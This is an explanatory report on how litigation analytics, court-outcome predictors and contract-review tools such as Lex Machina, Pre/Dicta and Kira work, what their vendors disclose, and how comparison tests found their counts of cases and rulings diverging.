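# Transparency and fairness of machine-learning tools that predict court outcomes or review contracts

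## How litigation analytics, outcome predictors and contract reviewers work

Lawyers, companies and some courts use machine-learning software to find out how a judge has ruled, to estimate who will win a dispute, and to check contracts for unwelcome terms. This software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Litigation analytics turns court records into statistics about judges, courts, lawyers and parties. An outcome predictor estimates how a court will decide a pending motion (a request for a ruling), claim or whole case. A contract review tool finds clauses in a contract and may compare them with the client's preferred standard.

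Attempts to predict rulings go back half a century. Charlotte Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* mentions two academics who forecast the outcome of Canadian real-estate tax disputes in the 1970s. They used k-nearest neighbours, an algorithm that finds the past cases most like the new one and bases its forecast on their results. In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, Pauline McBride found very few commercial products that predict judgments as a service, although legal search, document review and analytics have all sold well. Much of the software that lawyers associate with prediction therefore counts past rulings, and lawyers make the forecast themselves.

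### Lex Machina: from court filings to charts

Lex Machina, one of the first companies in this market, grew out of a public-interest project at Stanford University on patent litigation. LexisNexis, the legal publisher in the RELX group, bought it in 2015 and still owns it. The product is a subscription website that draws its data mainly from dockets, the running lists that courts keep of the filings and rulings in each case.

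Lex Machina says its software checks several public sources every 24 hours and copies what is new. The main one is PACER, the fee-charging system through which US federal courts release their dockets and documents. The others are the records of the International Trade Commission, the patent office and state courts. The filings come as PDFs, which text-recognition software converts into searchable text. A program named Lexpressions then tags the text and extracts the judge, parties, lawyers and law firms. The system also identifies the patents in dispute, the court's findings, the result and any damages, and links the filings in a timeline. COHUBICOL's *Lex Machina*, part of a European research project's review of legal-software vendors' claims, notes that the company does not specify whether Lexpressions or another component identifies the outcomes. This omission matters because the company's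 charts count those outcomes.

Court records do not always identify lawyers and their firms correctly. Dockets misspell names, and PACER often omits lawyers whom a court has admitted for a single case. When a lawyer changes firms, PACER may credit the new firm with the old firm's work. Lex Machina's *Attorney Data Engine* describes how software corrects these errors. It takes names and roles from the signature blocks at the end of filings, and uses daily snapshots of the docket to preserve which firm a lawyer belonged to at the time. Variant spellings of the same name are also merged, a step called normalisation. COHUBICOL points out that this is hard to do well because names follow no spelling rules, and that the company does not disclose how well its software does it. If the software merges the records of two lawyers with similar names, each lawyer's record will include the other's wins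 and losses.

Near the end of the process, Lex Machina's legal experts review the cases that the software flags. According to LexisNexis (2025), reviewers also resolve text-recognition and handwriting problems and confirm which judge presided at a trial. Where review depends on a flag, errors that the software does not flag stay in the data.

The lawyer sees the result as charts and lists, which she can narrow by case type, date, court, judge or finding. They show how long cases took, how they ended, what damages the court awarded and how often the judge granted a given kind of motion. LexisNexis' *Lex Machina Legal Analytics Software* reports coverage of more than ten million cases, 8,000 judges and all 94 federal district courts. State coverage is less complete. According to LexisNexis, the product added 1,200 state trial courts in November 2025, but only with docket-level data. The company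 argues that someone has to look at the documents to find motion results and damages in state courts, so for those courts the product can show who litigates where more reliably than who wins.

Published descriptions disagree on whether any of this amounts to prediction. COHUBICOL, whose research dates from March 2022, states that Lex Machina outputs no predictions but offers insights that lawyers may use to make their own. Alexander says the tool's outputs include estimates of how likely judges are to grant or deny certain motions. The current product fits COHUBICOL's description better. LexisNexis says it gives insights into "past behavior", with motion statistics by judge and court, but describes no function that takes the facts of a pending motion and returns a probability for it. Yet on the same page LexisNexis invites customers to "Anticipate the chances of success of your next motion".

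The same percentage can be a description or a prediction. Suppose a judge has granted 12 of 20 motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in employment cases, and a chart shows 60 percent. That figure describes those 20 motions. A lawyer who tells a client that the next motion has a 60 percent chance is making a prediction, which assumes that the next motion resembles the other 20. Even if it does, 20 motions is a small sample, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the judge's underlying rate runs from about 39 to 78 percent. If the lawyer counts only closer matches, she may be left with two grants out of three, and an interval from about 21 to 94 percent. Nathaniel Haas, a Los Angeles litigator interviewed for Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* (2026), similarly said that a judge's grant rate may not be very informative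 if it comes from a handful of cases or a mixture of dissimilar ones.

The language-model features of 2025 and 2026 have changed how lawyers reach these statistics more than the statistics themselves. In April 2025 LexisNexis added an assistant named Protégé to Lex Machina. It uses a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The model's instructions describe the structure of the database, and the model matches the user's question to that structure. LexisNexis (2025) gives the example of a user who asks how long copyright cases take in Nevada. The assistant sets the filters to the Nevada district court and copyright and links to the relevant charts, rather than generating an answer from what the model learned about law in training.

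LexisNexis expanded its general research product, Lexis+ with Protégé, on 27 October 2026, according to The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). Lawyers can now use one prompt box to bring up Lex Machina's analytics alongside dockets, news and their firm's own documents. They can choose the sources or let the software choose them, according to the company's release in Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026). LexisNexis says the sources remain visible, but a lawyer who sees a grant rate within an answer has less reason to open the list of cases behind it than one who built the list herself.

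### Outcome predictors: from features to a probability

An outcome predictor makes the forecast that a lawyer would otherwise make from a chart. Developers start with decided cases and describe each by its features, which in Alexander's account include the facts, legal claims, judge, lawyers, parties and court. Some features are already in a structured record, while people or software must extract others from text. Developers can also construct features, for instance by counting how often a lawyer has appeared before the same judge. A feature is usable only if a lawyer could know it before the ruling.

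Each past case also carries a label, the recorded answer from which the model learns, such as "motion granted". Developers must decide how to label some cases. If a judge grants a motion in part, for example, they must choose whether to count it as granted. A case that settles has no ruling to record.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates fit the labels. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An invented model for motions to dismiss (requests to end a case at the outset) might have a constant of −0.5, a weight of 0.3 for employment claims and a weight of 1.0 for plaintiffs who have no lawyer. An employment claim by a plaintiff without a lawyer scores −0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 0.8, and the model estimates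 a 69 percent chance that the judge will grant the motion. If the plaintiff has a lawyer, the score drops to −0.2 and the estimate to 45 percent. Training finds the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. A neural network is also trained to fit labels, but it may have millions of weights and take in the full text of a filing.

Lawyers turn down weak cases, so having a lawyer may mostly be a sign that the case was already strong. The drop in dismissal risk from 69 to 45 percent in the invented model therefore doesn't show that hiring a lawyer reduces the risk. Alexander makes this argument about models that use the lawyer's name as a feature. A lawyer's presence may predict a win because she is good at picking winning cases, and the model's forecast then relies on her selection. A feature that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy, and it can improve a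 forecast even if it is useless as advice.

A lawyer enters the characteristics of a new case into the finished tool and gets back an estimate with some measure of error. Alexander found such products in niches. Docket Alarm offered the likelihood of winning a patent case given the judge, technology, law firm or party. Blue J Tax covered Canadian tax disputes, and the British company CourtQuant advertised predictions of outcome and settlement. Some large law firms have built their own systems. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that some US courts consult about bail and sentencing, predicts a defendant's conduct, chiefly whether he or she will reoffend, rather than a court's ruling.

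### Kira and LawGeex: from annotated clauses to a playbook

Classic contract review tools learn in much the same way, except that their labels come from lawyers who annotate sample contracts. To train a tool to find assignment clauses, which govern whether a party may transfer the contract to someone else, lawyers mark every such passage in a set of contracts. The marked passages serve as positive examples and the rest of the text as negative ones, and a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, learns which wording separates them. What the classifier treats as an assignment clause therefore depends on the annotators' judgment. Given a new contract, it scores each passage and shows the user those above a cut-off.

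Kira uses machine learning to find and extract contract clauses. It launched around 2010 as DiligenceEngine, a name that reflects its original use in due diligence, when lawyers review a target company's contracts before a merger. Litera, a Chicago legal-software company, acquired Kira in 2021 (Ambrogi, 2026, *Litera Expands Kira’s AI Capabilities*). Kira comes with more than 1,400 pre-trained "smart fields", each of which finds one kind of clause or piece of information.

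On 28 July 2025 Litera announced language-model features for all Kira customers at no extra charge, according to Legal Support Network's *Kira Remains the Undisputed Leader in Contract Review*. The main addition is the generative smart field. A user describes in a prompt what to look for, in any language, and Kira looks for it without the annotation and training that a classifier needs. Kira can also search for a legal concept across many documents from one example, according to Above the Law's *Litera Launches Everything Everywhere More Or Less All At Once* (2025). Kira now combines its older extraction technology with generative AI, which legal teams can switch off for a given project if a client or regulator requires it. The subscription also includes Lito, a separate AI agent for everyday reviews in Word and Outlook, but Litera recommends Kira for high-stakes work.

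A hybrid contract reviewer combines pre-trained fields with fields that users write. The vendor can test a pre-trained field on annotated contracts before selling it, but the error rate of a newly written field is unknown until someone checks a sample by hand.

After finding a clause, a contract reviewer may also check whether the client should accept it. LawGeex, founded in 2014 and known for a contest against human lawyers, added this step with a playbook, the client's written rules on which terms it accepts, rejects or wants changed. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) describes the product as comparing an incoming contract with the company's policies, flagging clauses that deviate and producing a redlined version (one with proposed edits marked) for a lawyer to review. If the playbook accepts confidentiality duties of up to three years and a contract sets five, the software has to recognise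 the confidentiality clause, extract the term, apply the rule and propose "three" in place of "five". A wrong result can come from a machine-learning failure, such as the classifier missing the clause, or from a bad rule in the playbook.

LawGeex probably no longer exists as an independent company. CTech reports that LegalSifter acquired it in 2023. Superlegal, a later venture of LawGeex co-founders Noory Bechor and Ilan Admon, describes the same event as a sale of LawGeex's assets to competitors, in a release reposted as MetaTrader's *Superlegal Launches the AI Law Firm for U.S. Construction*. This is the best evidence because it is the founders' own account. Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Founders Launch Superlegal NewMod Firm* (2026) also says the company was broken up and sold. Two listings that show LawGeex as still operating appear to be out of date. AI Magazine lists it in May 2026 as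 a business run by Bechor, and CodeX's *Lawgeex*, an entry in a Stanford index of legal-technology companies, gives its status as active.

Superlegal is the next company from LawGeex's founders, though it is sometimes taken for a sister product. It keeps much of LawGeex's plan but serves small and medium-sized businesses instead of large corporations (Artificial Lawyer, *Back To The Future As LawGeex Offshoot Superlegal Bags $5m*, 2024). It advertises reviews in under 24 hours from $117 a contract, and a licensed attorney signs off on each. In June 2026 it opened a regulated law firm in Utah for the construction industry. Because lawyers are part of the service, any error rate for Superlegal would describe the software and the lawyers together.

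### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluations of classifiers and predictors tend to report precision, recall and the F1 score. Suppose a set of contracts contains 20 assignment clauses, and a tool flags 25 passages, 16 of which are assignment clauses. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are correct, 16 out of 25, or 0.64. Recall is the share of real clauses that the tool found, 16 out of 20, or 0.80. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the two by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives about 0.71.

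Accuracy alone would make this tool look better than it is. It made 13 mistakes in 1,000 passages (nine false alarms and four misses), so it was 98.7 percent accurate, but a tool that flagged nothing would be 98 percent accurate with a recall of zero. The F1 score avoids this problem, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, which few lawyers would do. In due diligence, nine false alarms take a few minutes to read, while the client may lose a deal because of one missed clause.

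If the vendor lowers the score at which a contract-review tool flags a passage, recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls. Lowering the cut-off has the same effect on an outcome predictor that reports "granted" whenever its estimate passes 50 percent. No overall figure shows whether the errors fall more heavily on one group of people, so checking that requires separate measures of fairness.

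### Two sources of opacity

Critics call many of these tools black boxes, meaning that outsiders cannot inspect how they work. The term covers two problems, complexity and secrecy. The invented model above is easy to follow because it has only three numbers, each with a meaning, but nobody can follow a neural network of several million weights, even with every weight printed out. Secrecy can make even a three-number model just as closed to outsiders, because the vendor may withhold the code, the training data, the list of features or the test results.

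Publishing how a tool works removes secrecy but does little to make a complex model understandable. For that, researchers have developed methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a result. Alexander notes that such methods now exist for even the most opaque models, though the field has not settled on one set of practices. For commercial tools, she puts more weight on secrecy, because access is expensive or unavailable, the inputs are not always clear, and the vendors hide the algorithms. Lex Machina's grant rates, for example, are very simple statistics, but the software used to select the rulings behind them is proprietary. The language models of 2025 and 2026 add complexity to products whose workings were already secret.

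A tool can also be partly secret. LexisNexis lets users open the filings behind a Lex Machina figure, so a lawyer can check whether the judge granted the 12 motions counted in it. However, the list does not show a thirteenth motion that the crawler never collected or that the software attributed to another judge.

### Who uses the tools, and whom they affect

Most users are lawyers. In Lex Machina's 2026 survey of 207 people at US law firms, 86 percent of those at firms with more than 50 attorneys said they used litigation analytics, compared with 44 percent at smaller firms. The vendor ran the survey and every respondent agreed that analytics add value, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already liked the product. LexisNexis also lists in-house counsel, liability insurers, litigation funders, government agencies and courts as users of Protégé in Lex Machina. Kira's users are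 mainly lawyers who handle transactions, in fields such as mergers, real estate and banking.

The tools affect more people than just their users, and many of those people never see the software. Judges are the subject of statistics they did not compile. Law firms consult the data when they hire from rivals, and companies do so when they choose outside counsel, so a lawyer can lose work because the software got their record wrong. A person may be unable to find a lawyer because a model rated their claim poorly. The other side in a negotiation may not know that a playbook generated the edits it receives. McBride calls the tools "engines of influence" because they affect the advice lawyers give, the content of contracts and in the end what citizens do, without dictating any of it.

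## What vendors disclose about their tools

Two research groups have checked whether these tools are black boxes. A European team read public material on legal software, and a Canadian team interviewed vendors and tried their products.

### Lex Machina's claims and the evidence for them

The European project, COHUBICOL (Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law), profiled Lex Machina in its *Typology of Legal Technologies* (Diver, McBride and colleagues, 2022). The typology covers 30 systems, which include commercial products, research papers and datasets. For each one, lawyers and computer scientists recorded the developer's claims, the evidence they could find and the problems they could foresee. They relied on public information and their own knowledge of the technology. They chose systems that might change how law takes effect, so the 30 aren't a random sample of the market.

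Diver and colleagues examined whether vendors could back up their claims before turning to bias or explainability. They argue that users cannot assess either until they understand how a tool operates. For example, nobody can tell whether the grant rate Lex Machina reports for a judge is skewed without knowing how the software recognises a grant.

Lex Machina advertised "the most detailed and accurate Outcome Analytics in the industry". COHUBICOL had no information on the training material, the techniques used in the components or how well they performed, and concluded that it was hard to tell whether the product delivers the claimed benefit. The only way it found for customers to assess the product was through a demonstration. A team limited to the same public material would have reached this conclusion whether the software made few errors or many.

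According to COHUBICOL, the company has published granted US patents, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub and a 2011 conference paper, *Risk Analysis for Intellectual Property Litigation*, by Mihai Surdeanu and four co-authors. COHUBICOL also found slides from a 2012 talk outlining the software's layers. But it found no scientific publication that describes the product's components, and the paper and slides are now well over a decade old. The patents are also of limited help, because a patent describes an invention and doesn't have to include how often the finished product makes mistakes.

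In its statement on transparency, Lex Machina says that customers can trace every figure to the document or dataset behind it. The company promises case lists, definitions and a record of the user's search steps, and it calls competitors' failure to provide source data "an alarming red flag". It reports that the courts' data in PACER contain more than 100 spellings of one global law firm's name, but the statement includes no error rate for Lex Machina's own work.

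The case lists let a customer measure part of that error rate herself. If she opens 50 randomly chosen cases that the software counts as grants and finds no mistake, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of such entries are wrong. This check measures precision, but to measure recall she would have to search the court's dockets for rulings the software missed, which takes far longer. Lex Machina's reviewers already correct the software's output, so the company presumably has some of these numbers and could publish them.

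Diver and colleagues do not keep the *Typology* up to date. LexisNexis' 2025 descriptions of its human review and new assistant cover some of the process that COHUBICOL could not see.

### What eleven vendors told researchers in Montreal

Vendors may tell a researcher more than they put on a website. For the Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal, Slama and Louis (2023) studied 11 tools in *Étude comparative d’outils d’intelligence artificielle offerts par les Legaltechs*. Their team, half lawyers and half engineers, asked each vendor a standard set of questions during a demonstration. If the salesperson could not answer, the team asked for an engineer. The team then planned to try each product for 7 to 15 days. Only vendors that offered a demonstration or trial qualified, so they are probably more open than vendors in general. The technical details also came from the vendors,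 so the study is better evidence of what vendors will disclose than of whether their answers are accurate.

The answers varied widely. CanLII, a free Canadian legal database run by a non-profit, named the formula behind its keyword search (BM25, which scores documents by how often the search words occur in them) and explained how it uses citation counts to rank results. The entry for LawGeex and its sister brand Superlegal, which then belonged to the same company, is much less detailed. It describes an AI trained on thousands of contracts and refined by legal experts but names no technique. According to the developers, the system cut the time to conclude a contract by 70 percent and legal fees by 90 percent.

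Only the two outcome predictors in the study came with an accuracy figure. Blue J, the Canadian tax predictor, guaranteed more than 90 percent reliability, and the French company Case Law Analytics reported 75 to 90 percent. Vendors of the contract tools made claims about speed, which has little to do with whether the tools miss clauses. BlackBoiler, which edits contracts in the style of a client's past revisions, said review time had fallen from 45 minutes to 14. It also offered a more useful figure, a "coverage score" giving the share of each document that the software could interpret. A lawyer can use this score to decide how much to read herself, but it doesn't measure whether the suggested edits are right.

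Slama and Louis count publishing a reliability figure as good practice, even though users cannot verify it, because it offers at least some justification of the algorithm's performance. This seems generous, because a tool can score well by always predicting the more common result. Without the test cases, or at least the share that each side won, a customer cannot tell how much a 90 percent score improves on that method.

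Few vendors in the study mentioned taking bias into account when they developed their products. Many trained customers to use the software, but none offered training on algorithmic bias, the use of data, statistics or methods of calculation. The first finding needs some caution because the team's published criteria cover the type of model, the training data, the annotation and the reliability of results, but have no heading for bias. Some vendors may have said nothing about it because nobody asked them. The finding on training is firmer, since a vendor that offers a course has good reason to mention it.

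In an English summary of the study, Slama singles out Luminance, a British contract-software company, for its transparency. Luminance had given the team a document on its security standards, covering privacy, incident response and certifications. Clients need this information to judge whether their documents are safe, but it does not explain how the software decides that a clause is unusual.

### Case Law Analytics

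Case Law Analytics was much more open about how it reaches a result. According to Slama and Louis, the company first asked judges and lawyers which criteria matter in each type of dispute. It covered 25 types, with about 50 criteria each on average and as many as 150. Legal annotators, mostly law students, then extracted those criteria from hundreds of thousands of decisions, and the company trained its models on the results. The user enters the criteria for a new case by hand and receives the probability of a ruling against the defendant, a chart of the likely amounts and a ranking of the criteria that counted most towards the prediction.

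A lawyer who uses this product therefore knows which facts the model received, because she typed them in. She can change one and see how the output responds. Determining whether the ranking is a faithful explanation requires separate tests.

The company also told the team that it does not reproduce discriminatory biases when it detects them. This assurance covers only the biases it detects, and Slama and Louis do not describe how the company looks for discrimination or what it changes after finding some. A model can also learn discrimination through a proxy, such as a person's occupation or address, that looks harmless in a list of criteria.

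Slama and Louis point out that even when developers can remove the biases in past decisions from a tool's predictions, they must decide whether to do so. Users need to know what the developers chose. Suppose that courts in some type of case award women less than men for the same injury. A model that reproduces this gap gives a female client a realistic forecast, but may lead her lawyer to settle for less. A model without the gap estimates what a fair court would award, which may be more than she will get. Either could be defensible, but a lawyer who doesn't know which kind of forecast the tool gives may advise the client badly.

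Legaltech Hub's directory entry, *Case Law Analytics by LexisNexis*, indicates that Case Law Analytics now belongs to the same corporate group as Lex Machina. The entry describes simulations in more than 20 areas of law that give probabilities for rulings and ranges for damages and settlements.

### Pre/Dicta

Pre/Dicta, a New York company that launched its product in July 2022, is harder to assess. Its tool predicts whether a US federal judge will grant a motion to dismiss, and for a filed case the user only has to enter the case number. The company is open about its unusual approach, which relies heavily on facts about the judge.

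Pre/Dicta's launch release, *How Will a Federal Judge Rule on Your Motion to Dismiss?*, lists judges' net worth, education, work experience and political affiliation among its data points. Li, in the ABA Journal, adds where judges live, and the podcast Law Disrupted adds the gender and ethnicity of judges, parties and lawyers. Dan Rabinowitz, the chief executive, declined to reveal the full list to LawNext for *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022). Later reports put the number of data points at about 120 or at 50 to 100 per case, though the two figures may measure different things.

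Published accounts disagree on whether Pre/Dicta's software takes the type of case into account. "We don't look at the law or the facts", Rabinowitz said in Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023), and Law Disrupted describes predictions made without information about the nature of the case. However, Dewey B Strategic's *Pre/Dicta Adds 3 New Motion Outcome Predictions and Doppelganger AI Capability* (2023) lists the cause of action among the inputs, and in LawNext's 2022 demonstration the software displayed the "nature of suit", a category that appears on the docket. Most likely, the model uses this category but does not analyze the complaint.

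Pre/Dicta's accuracy claim has barely changed in four years. In 2022, Rabinowitz told LawNext that the figure was 86.7 percent, and about three points lower for newly appointed judges. In 2023, he told Axios it was 86 percent, and 81 percent for new judges. Two months later, Pre/Dicta (2023) claimed 85 percent across all 94 federal district courts. The company's current profile on the website of ILTA, a legal-technology association, gives the same figure.

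In its launch release, Pre/Dicta calls the accuracy "verified" but doesn't name a verifier, and no one outside the company appears to have published a test. The company says it tested its predictions against rulings by more than 1,500 judges over ten years of federal cases. It doesn't say whether the model was trained on those rulings, which would inflate the score, or how the company counted motions that judges granted in part.

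The 85 percent accuracy figure applied only to motions to dismiss, according to LawNext's *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023). For summary judgment, class certification and other motions that the company added that year, the software showed how similar judges had ruled in similar cases. The product now covers ten types of motion, as well as appeals, but the company's stated accuracy is still for motions to dismiss.

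Axios reported that in suits against corporations, judges appointed by Democrats dismissed 59 percent of the time and those appointed by Republicans 58 percent. As a rough baseline, a program that always predicted dismissal would be right in 58 or 59 of every 100 such cases. If Pre/Dicta's 86 percent held for the same cases, it would cut the errors from about 41 to 14, which would be impressive. An experienced litigator's predictions would be harder to beat than this baseline. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge, told Axios that people who know their court and its judges can probably predict outcomes "well over 50%" of the time. A fair comparison would have such people and the software forecast the same undecided motions.

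Independent research suggests that Pre/Dicta's method can work to some degree. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, assembled 112,312 civil suits from US district courts and found that biographical facts about the judges helped predict their decisions. They also showed that the courts assign cases to judges at random, which matters because differences between judges could otherwise come from the cases they receive. This research does not establish whether Pre/Dicta's accuracy is 85 percent or 65 percent.

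Some of the company's forecasts also imply much more than a modest statistical effect. At launch, Pre/Dicta gave Elon Musk a 97 percent chance of having a California lawsuit dismissed by one judge and a 9 percent chance with another, although each had denied 55 percent of motions to dismiss in securities cases. Only one judge would decide the motion, and a single ruling can't show whether a probability was right. The company could test its forecasts by collecting all the motions to which the software gave about a 97 percent chance and checking whether judges granted about 97 percent of them. Statisticians call this calibration, and the company could publish the results without revealing any of the software's inputs.

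### New disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Pre/Dicta has become more open about individual predictions. In August 2025 it introduced a feature that shows users the past cases behind a forecast, with links to the filings on PACER (LawNext, *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling*, 2025). Users can also isolate a trait, such as the judge's political affiliation, and see whether it changes the result. At launch the software provided only general explanations, such as that female judges grant motions more often when a boutique firm represents the plaintiff. A list of cases is much better because a lawyer can read them and decide whether they resemble her own. But she still can't see how much weight the model gave each case, and if she filters for winning cases only, she won't see how often the same arguments lost.

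A newer company, Predict.Law, described its data sources at an open meeting in January 2026. According to CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026), the company forecasts personal-injury cases from data that include county court records and anonymised case histories shared by plaintiffs' law firms. Outsiders could in principle collect the court records, but even with a full description of the dataset they could not rebuild it, because they have no access to the firms' case histories.

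### Why vendors keep secrets

Competition is the usual reason for withholding details. Slama and Louis accept that companies in a crowded market do not want to give away the technology that distinguishes them, and they declined to rank the tools' technology partly because confidentiality limited what they could learn about it. The argument is strong for litigation analytics because court records are public. Much of what a company like Lex Machina sells is the work of cleaning and tagging those records, and a rival with the same software could offer much the same product. Vendors of contract tools may also withhold details because their training documents can include clients' confidential agreements.

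Vendors may also withhold technical details while patents are pending. LawNext's *Ross Cofounder Returns to Legal Tech* (2024) reports that Jimoh Ovbiagele, a co-founder of Bench IQ, which uses language models to analyse judges' rulings, said he could not yet give such details for this reason. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months, so a pending patent can justify delaying disclosure but not withholding it permanently.

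These reasons do little to justify withholding test results. A competitor cannot copy a product from its error rate, the dates of its test cases or a comparison with a simple baseline. Slama and Louis also found that some vendors explained their technology clearly on their websites without revealing anything strategic. A company's silence doesn't prove that its tool is inaccurate or biased. The company might have poor results or might never have run a proper test, but it might equally fear that a rival will advertise a higher number from an easier test.

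Users of Lex Machina and Pre/Dicta can open the court filings behind the results, but the term "black box" better describes the tools' methods and testing. Customers can also test a product without the vendor's help, as law librarians did when they put the same questions to several litigation analytics services.

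## Tests that put the same questions to competing litigation analytics products

In 2019 a group of 27 librarians from law firms and universities put the same 16 questions to seven litigation analytics products, and they updated the results in 2020. The questions were the kind their lawyers ask, such as how many motions to dismiss for failure to state a claim had been filed before Judge Janis Sammartino in the Southern District of California, and what percentage she had granted. According to ABA Journal's *Not all litigation analytics products are created equal*, the librarians checked the answers by running the same queries as docket searches and reviewing the results by hand. They tested only federal district court data and left out tools that analyse the language of judges' opinions.

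### Six answers to one question

The best-known question was how many patent cases the law firm Irell & Manella had handled before Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware since the start of 2007.

| Product | Owner | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | Bloomberg | 0 |
| Monitor Suite | Thomson Reuters | 5 |
| Docket Alarm | Fastcase | 6 |
| Westlaw Edge | Thomson Reuters | 11 |
| Lex Machina | LexisNexis | 13 |
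| Docket Navigator | Docket Navigator | 14 |

The seventh product, Lexis Context, could not yet search by law firm, according to the feature tables in LawNext's *Legal Analytics Products Deliver Widely Divergent Results, Study Shows* (2019).

No two counts match, so at most one of them is right. The text of the ABA Journal article doesn't give the manual review's total, so the size of each product's error is unknown. The highest count isn't necessarily the closest, because a product can also include cases that don't belong. Tanya Livshits, one of the librarians who presented the study, ran research at Irell & Manella, and someone in her position would immediately reject a count of zero, but a lawyer at another firm would have little reason to doubt a count of five.

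Westlaw Edge returned its 11 cases only when the testers chose the court first and then filtered by firm and judge. It returned none when they started with the firm and judge, and three when they started with patent cases and filtered by firm. Filters applied to one fixed list give the same result in any order, so the software was probably searching different sets of records depending on where the user began.

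Alexander also reports that the products' counts of summary-judgment opinions issued by Judge Barbara Lynn of the Northern District of Texas in patent cases ranged from nine to 32. She calls such disagreement an "existential problem" for outcome prediction, since a model trained on these records has the same gaps.

Above the Law describes an earlier test in which Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian, compared the top ten results from six case-law search services and found that only about 7 percent of the cases appeared in all six. Those services rank cases by relevance, which competent designers can judge differently, whereas how often a firm appeared before a judge is a matter of record.

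The librarians had not published their full findings when LawNext reported on them, and these accounts give figures for only two of the 16 questions. The presenters may have picked striking examples, although LawNext says answers to the other questions varied in a similar way. The librarians declared no winner, but they found that the products with the most functions tended to be the hardest to use. Jean O'Grady, who co-chaired the session where they presented the results, asks whether lawyers can be expected to know about features that librarians miss (O’Grady, in *What Do Law Firms Need To Know About Purchasing Litigation Analytics Products?*).

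### Why the counts differed

All seven products drew on PACER, but none held all of it. Michael Sander, founder of Docket Alarm, told the ABA Journal that buying every record would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, so companies set a budget and download what they need. For scale, the courts collected $154.1 million in PACER fees in fiscal 2025, according to Fix the Court's *Group letter on the Open Courts Act* (2026). But cost can't fully explain the different counts, because Thomson Reuters owned two of the products and they gave counts of five and 11.

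Another cause is the code that classifies a suit by subject. A lawyer who files a federal civil case must pick one "nature of suit" code from more than 90 on a cover sheet. On the form in U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Part 2 Jurisdiction Venue Service*, the lawyer must mark only one box, even if the complaint contains several kinds of claim. According to the ABA Journal's summary of a 2017 study by Christina Boyd and David Hoffman on the codes' reliability, the codes describe employment discrimination and intellectual property complaints very well, but do much worse for contract, property and tort cases.

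Errors occur even in the stronger categories. In *Not All Legal Analytics Tools Are Created Equal* (2019), Josh Becker, then chairman of Lex Machina, points out that PACER codes *Oracle v. Google*, a landmark copyright case, as a patent case. Oracle had also sued over patents, so the code was incomplete rather than false, but a copyright search that relied on it would miss the case. In 2019 Lex Machina and Docket Navigator covered only certain types of case. If a lawyer filed a suit with a patent claim under a contract code, those vendors might never have downloaded it.

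PACER's errors in names and firms cause further losses. O'Grady reports that some law firms appear there under more than 1,000 name variants. Sander added that some products may not count a firm's lawyers when a court has admitted them for only a single case. This may explain part of the spread in the Irell & Manella counts, because the firm is based in California and its lawyers would often need such admission in Delaware.

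Two products can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they count different things. Under its counting rules, Docket Navigator treats an injunction against three parties as three injunctions, and a company sued in two cases as two parties. It takes case end dates from PACER, which it warns is "not always completely accurate".

Vendors cannot tell from the docket how well a firm's settlements turned out. Alexander, citing other scholars, notes that reliable data on settled claims are missing because the terms are unavailable. Suppose a law firm brings 100 claims, settles 70 and wins ten of the 30 that a court decides. Its recorded win rate is 33 percent, but the 70 settlements may have paid its clients well or badly. A firm that settles its strong claims and litigates the doubtful ones will look worse than it is. A model trained only on decided cases also learns from an unrepresentative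 sample.

### How missing rulings change a judge's grant rate

A few missing rulings distort grant rates most in the small samples that lawyers tend to look at. If a product finds ten motions of one type before a judge, six of them granted, it reports a grant rate of 60 percent. If it missed four denials, the true rate is six out of 14, or 43 percent, which means the judge denied most of these motions. If it missed four grants instead, the true rate is ten out of 14, or 71 percent. Omissions distort the rate less when they fall evenly on grants and denials, but a vendor can't assume that they fall evenly. For example, software may overlook a short order denying a motion more easily than a long opinion granting one.

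Even a complete count of ten motions leaves a wide confidence interval. By Wilson's method, for an observed rate p in n motions and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 6 grants in 10 motions (p = 0.6, n = 10), the interval runs from about 31 to 83 percent. For 60 grants in 100 motions, it narrows to between 50 and 69 percent, but few judges decide 100 closely similar motions. The formula does not account for missing rulings, so the real uncertainty in a product's figure is wider than the interval.

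Comparisons between judges are even less reliable. Suppose two judges each have a 50 percent chance of granting any such motion. In samples of ten motions each, the number they grant will differ by two or more about half the time. A lawyer who sees 60 percent for one judge and 40 percent for the other may therefore be seeing only chance variation. A product could show this uncertainty by printing the number of motions and an uncertainty interval beside each percentage.

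### The comparison that Docket Navigator commissioned

Docket Navigator hired Feit Consulting to compare its service with Lex Machina, and it wrote the ten questions and supplied the answer key. It describes the study as "unbiased" in its *Special Reports*. For Feit's *Patent Litigation Research*, four researchers from large US law firms, all regular users of Lex Machina, tried to reproduce the answers in Lex Machina. Their results were inconsistent, so Feit brought them together to agree on the best search for each question. The researchers preferred Docket Navigator on nine questions and called the other a tie.

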